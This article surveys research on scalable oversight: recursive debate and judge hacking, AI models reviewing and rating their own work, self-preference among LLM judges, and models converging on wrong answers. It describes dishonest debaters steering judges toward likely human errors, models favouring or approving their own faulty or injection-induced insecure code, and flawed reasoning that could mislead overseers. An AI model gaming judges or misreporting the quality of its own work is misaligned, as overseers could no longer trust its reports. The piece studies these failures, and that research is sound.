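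Debaters can make shared errors more harmful by steering a debate towards them. In some proposed forms of debate, the two AI systems break a large question into smaller ones, follow a single branch, and ask a person to judge only the last sub-question. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), is about debates of this kind. Liu and colleagues cite it for both the benefits and the vulnerabilities of juries.

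Suppose people misjudge 2% of sub-questions at random and a dishonest debater can choose among 50. The chance that a person would misjudge at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With three judges who err independently, a majority would be wrong on only about 0.12% of sub-questions, and the debater's chance of finding one would drop to about 6%. If the three judges all make the same mistakes, the debater's chance stays at 64%. A jury therefore helps against this strategy only if its members make different mistakes, which is hard to arrange when they share a profession or a culture.

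In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues deal with the problem partly by restricting the subject. Their argument that a debate-trained AI researcher is safe assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. They limit the system to technical questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and exclude value judgments.

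A UK AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes changing the debate itself. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and her opponent, Bob, may overwrite the human judge's answers on a small share of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many human errors, whichever questions they fell on. It is hard to decide which set of questions the share should refer to. People might be wrong on 2% of the questions they normally meet, but on nearly all of the strange ones that trained debaters choose to ask them.

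A commenter on the post raised the opposite problem, that Alice could struggle to prove even true statements. If Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the main question, he could overwrite every relevant answer and stay within his limit, because the relevant questions are a tiny share of all possible questions. A lower limit would help Alice but protect against fewer of the judge's mistakes. Another commenter asked how to measure the judges' error rate, and a reply suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. If those teams shared the judges' beliefs, the error rate would look lower than it is.

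## AI models that judge their own work

The AI model that developers use as a judge is often the same model that produced the work. Coding agents, for example, review their own changes before anyone merges them. A model that reviews its answer in the same conversation has a prior position, because that answer is part of the text it continues from. It also arrived at that position itself, unlike the AI judges that researchers instructed to hold a false belief. This makes it less independent than it looks, even though it has no career or reputation to protect. A fresh copy of the model hasn't seen the conversation, but it has had the same training and tends to make the same mistakes.

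Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a reviewer solves each question and approves the answers that match its own. An independent reviewer that also gets 80 right, and whose mistakes are spread evenly over four wrong answers, would approve 64 right answers and one wrong one. A copy of the model that also gets 80 right, but repeats 15 of the model's 20 mistakes and answers the other five questions correctly, would approve 75 right answers and 15 wrong ones. About 98% of the answers the independent reviewer approves would be right, compared with 83% of those the copy approves. Because the copy approves more answers, an organization could easily mistake it for the better reviewer.

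### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error in its own answer because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by putting identical errors either in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued, or in a user's message, which the model then answered. An error might be as simple as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1.

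The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder problems with errors that AI models had really made. Tsui counted how often a model still reached the right final answer, and defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model that recovers equally well in both cases scores zero, and one that never recovers from its own errors scores 100%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. All 14 were answering without the long written reasoning that newer models produce first. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, averaged 41.4%:

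| Claude Sonnet 4 | Right when the error is the user's | Right when the error is its own | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| School mathematics | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Harder problems | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

Lack of knowledge can't explain the first row, because the model corrected nearly all of these errors when a user made them. A bias toward its own writing isn't a good explanation either, since the model had not written the errors. The two versions also differ in more than whose error it is, because a correction is a natural reply to a user who says that 1 + 1 is 3, but a model that has just finished a sentence has no new message to reply to. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate these influences and attributes the effect to the error's role in the conversation, not to authorship.

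The blind spot probably comes from the training data. People who write example answers for training tend to write polished ones. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might mark a change of mind. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training one small model on 5,306 examples from a set written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%.

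A much simpler remedy was to add the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. In school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% that models achieved when the error was the user's. "But" and "However" also helped, to a lesser extent. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, though, so doubting the text is always correct. The benchmark measures something like an adoption rate but not a retention rate, and "Wait" might also lead models to abandon correct answers.

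Planted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it may be. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. Many of the test questions were very hard, and larger models might do better. But for these models, making the mistake look like the user's rarely helped, presumably because they often didn't know the right answer.

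### Whether the gap has closed

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, have mostly closed the gap on Tsui's measure. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had blind spots of 46%, 69% and 32% on the three tests. After training on 600,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek, it scored 11%, −3% and −5%. The negative scores mean it did slightly better with its own errors than with a user's.

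A model can reach the right answer without correcting an error in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models from DeepSeek's R1 family on school mathematics problems, with errors planted in the models' reasoning. The models reached the right answer while leaving the error in place in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected the error in 43% of these cases and 82% of a harder set. Reasoning that contains a false step but reaches a correct conclusion could mislead an overseer who reads it to check the answer.

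In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often models explicitly correct a false claim planted in their reasoning. They asked each model to check its work, and in some versions they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. Repeating the claim outside the model's reasoning raised the correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points, a significant gain in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93% on mathematics. Of the two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20B already flagged 77% of the errors and did not improve significantly, while Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 53% to 83% when the claim appeared as a memory.

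Each combination had only 30 problems, and the repetition gave the models a hint by singling out the one false claim. In a test on one model, Chen and colleagues marked the claim with plain brackets or tags, without attributing it to anyone, and this alone produced part of the gain. In real use, nobody knows in advance which claim to single out.

Correcting a sum is also an easier test than judging whether one's own work is good enough to use. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgment in ten models, including GPT-5. The models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. They rated the same code either in the conversation where they had written it or in a new one, where it appeared in a user's message.

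In a new conversation, models rated a working fix above a failing one in about 99% of pairs. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated its code in its next turn, and to 89% when it rated the code in the same reply. Assuming the ratings for good and bad code are normally distributed with equal variance, *d′*, which measures how well the ratings separate the two, dropped from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. So the models became more generous mainly to code that didn't work, and a stricter passing mark could not fully correct for that. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw that a malicious instruction had induced them to write.

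Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce this bias. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and the bias was much weaker when another model's code was presented in the conversation as the judge's own. The gap has therefore narrowed most for math problems with definite answers, and has persisted in at least some reasoning models when they approve their own work.

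### Review in a fresh session

If the conversation causes the trouble, a developer can start a new one. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, 10 each of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, such as a business-day calculator that counted Saturdays. The same model reviewed the work in four ways, three times each. The table gives the average number of planted errors found per piece and the number of findings that matched no planted error. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right, and a perfect score is 100%.

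| Review | What the reviewer sees | Errors found (of 5) | Other findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 1.4 | 3.1 | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 1.4 | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with instructions | The work and the original request | 1.1 | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7% |

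The paper's first version, from March 2026, reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew part of that claim in a later version. The fresh session had come first in only one of the three runs. Song also excluded one run of the same-session review, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so nobody could confirm that they came from the model. Only the fresh session's advantage over a second review in the same session remains statistically significant. Its lead over a single same-session review is 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

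Language differences complicate even the surviving result. The fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean, while the program that matched findings to planted errors compared keywords with a Korean answer key. This could have pushed the result in either direction. The errors were also planted, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes a model makes out of ignorance, which are the ones a copy would be likely to repeat.

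Song used the same method on the paper itself. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, and another then found that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names. The published first version still credited Tsui with figures that Song later could not find in Tsui's paper. Fresh sessions evidently catch some errors, but someone must decide which findings are right, since about two thirds of the findings matched no planted error. Song's procedure allows the findings to go back to the original session, in which case the model that wrote the work would again judge objections to it.

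### Telling favouritism from a correct verdict

A judge that picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be the best one. Researchers have found several ways to tell the difference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score the judge gave its own answer and subtracts a reference score that represents the answer's real quality. This method is only as reliable as the reference scores.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising American physicians, then ranked the full set of answers without knowing which model had written each one. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven rank it fifth on average, its bias is three places. A model isn't counted as biased merely for ranking its own good answer highly, because the other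 judges can recognize the answer's quality too.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The places in this table are calculated from the win rates and biases that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place other judges gave them | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
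| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also usually ranked it first or second. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower win rate but three times the bias. A study that counted only wins would have wrongly concluded that Claude Opus 5 was the more biased model.

The figure of 1.22 is slightly too high as a measure of how far a judge lifts its own work. When a judge promotes its own answer, it pushes the others down, which makes the models that wrote them look more biased. If every judge lifts its own answer by *x* places from an otherwise shared ranking, the other seven answers drop by *x*/7 places on average, and the measured bias is 8*x*/7. Under that assumption, a measured bias of 1.22 means the judges lifted their own answers by about 1.07 places.

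Hiding who wrote each answer did not usefully reduce the bias. Judges were slightly less biased, by 0.09 places, when they could see the names. They probably respond to style, or to the kinds of evidence they would have chosen themselves. A judge that prefers short answers and writes short answers will rank its own work highly without recognizing it. Whether that is unfair is debatable, but it would mislead a hospital that used the ranking to choose a model. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so nobody yet knows which judges came closest to clinical opinion.

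Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a judge model had got wrong and recorded how often it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. They then repeated the test with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's. On one general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote on average, and other models' wrong answers about 43%. Only the difference of 19 points is self-preference. The 43% reflects the judge's inability to identify the right answer to questions it had itself got wrong.

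Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Almost no self-preference remained on mathematics problems, but more remained on translation and following open-ended instructions. This fits the large bias in the medical study, where the answers were long and judging them depended more on taste. The models in these comparisons were also older and mostly smaller than those in the medical study.

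Errors caused by the judge's ignorance, which Roytburg and colleagues excluded, still matter to someone relying on the judge. A wrong answer does as much harm when it wins through ignorance as when it wins because the judge wrote it. Fixing favouritism would not help with ignorance, but using a judge with different knowledge might help with both.

### When models talk each other out of right answers

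Models can also rule on their disagreements with each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues gave expert-level questions to two pairs of models: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers kept 620 questions on which exactly one member of the pair was right. The models then discussed each question for up to five turns. At every turn, each model identified the point in dispute and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model read the discussion and gave the final ruling.

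Each consultant was therefore a party that repeatedly ruled on its own case. The counts of what they did yield a retention and an adoption rate for each turn:

| Consultant | Kept its answer when right | Switched when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 41% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 73% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched about 86% of the time whether it was right or wrong, so its *d′* was near zero. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best at distinguishing when it was right from when it was wrong, with a *d′* of about 0.56. In a disagreement, a model's behavior depended more on its general readiness to switch than on who was right. These rates count turns, so questions on which the models kept swapping answers have more weight.

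The difficulty of the questions also mattered. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three question sets, Claude Sonnet 4 started with the right answer to 64% of the disputed questions. After it discussed them with GPT-4o, only 38% to 39% of the final rulings were right, mostly because the two consultants had agreed on the wrong answer. The judges had little effect. GPT-4o-mini, the judge for which the researchers report the figure, adopted the pair's agreed answer in all but 2 of 607 cases. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking did better. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Kimi was right 65% of the time before discussion, and the rulings afterward were right 74% to 77% of the time.

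Jiang and colleagues compared discussion with a debate in which each model had to defend its first answer throughout. Final rulings were right 62.1% of the time after discussion and 49.2% after debate. Always siding with the stronger consultant would have been right 64.6% of the time, but a judge would have to know which one was stronger. Discussion helped most when the judge was weak. Stronger judges did slightly better with debates, presumably because they could use the conflicting arguments.

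The researchers conclude that well-calibrated consultants make discussion work, and report much better calibration scores (lower is better) for moves to a right answer than for moves to a wrong one. But they coded "high" confidence as 75%, so a model that always reports high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54. It was apparently almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so a judge could not have used its confidence to spot a mistaken consensus.

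### Which human remedies carry over

Bonuses for accuracy and protection from blame have no direct counterpart for a model, because it has no personal stake in an ordinary review. Model behavior that resembles human bias seems to come from training and from the text the model is continuing. But as with models, people in the laboratory judged their own arguments more critically when they believed someone else had written them.

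Recusal is easier to arrange for a model than for a person, such as a doctor who cannot forget a diagnosis, because a developer can easily delete the model's conversation. Khullar and colleagues' results are the best reason to do so, since Song's are too weak to establish a general benefit. However, a fresh reviewer lacks background, such as why the user wanted an odd-looking feature. Courts worry about losing the same kind of background when they replace an informed judge. Giving Song's reviewer the original request did not improve its reviews, but the request is only one kind of background.

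Deleting the conversation doesn't remove the ignorance or taste that a reviewer shares with the model it reviews. To address those, the reviewer should be a different model, preferably from another developer. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels drawn from several model families, though even these can fail because models from different families also share errors. Where possible, a check that doesn't depend on any model's opinion is better. Chen and colleagues note that when models do correct themselves, they usually have an outside signal, such as the result of running the code.

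Adding "Wait" resembles asking people to consider the opposite, which worked in the death-penalty experiments. Developers can use it freely if they also measure how many right answers it turns into wrong ones. Presenting a model's claim as somebody else's is similarly attractive, but the model may trust the supposed source too much. The models that Chen and colleagues tested adopted a false claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. A single instruction to trust the source without checking removed that resistance.

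Developers should test any remedy on work that the reviewing model has just produced. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Self-attribution bias is weak or absent on such examples, so a monitor can pass the test and then approve its own faulty code.
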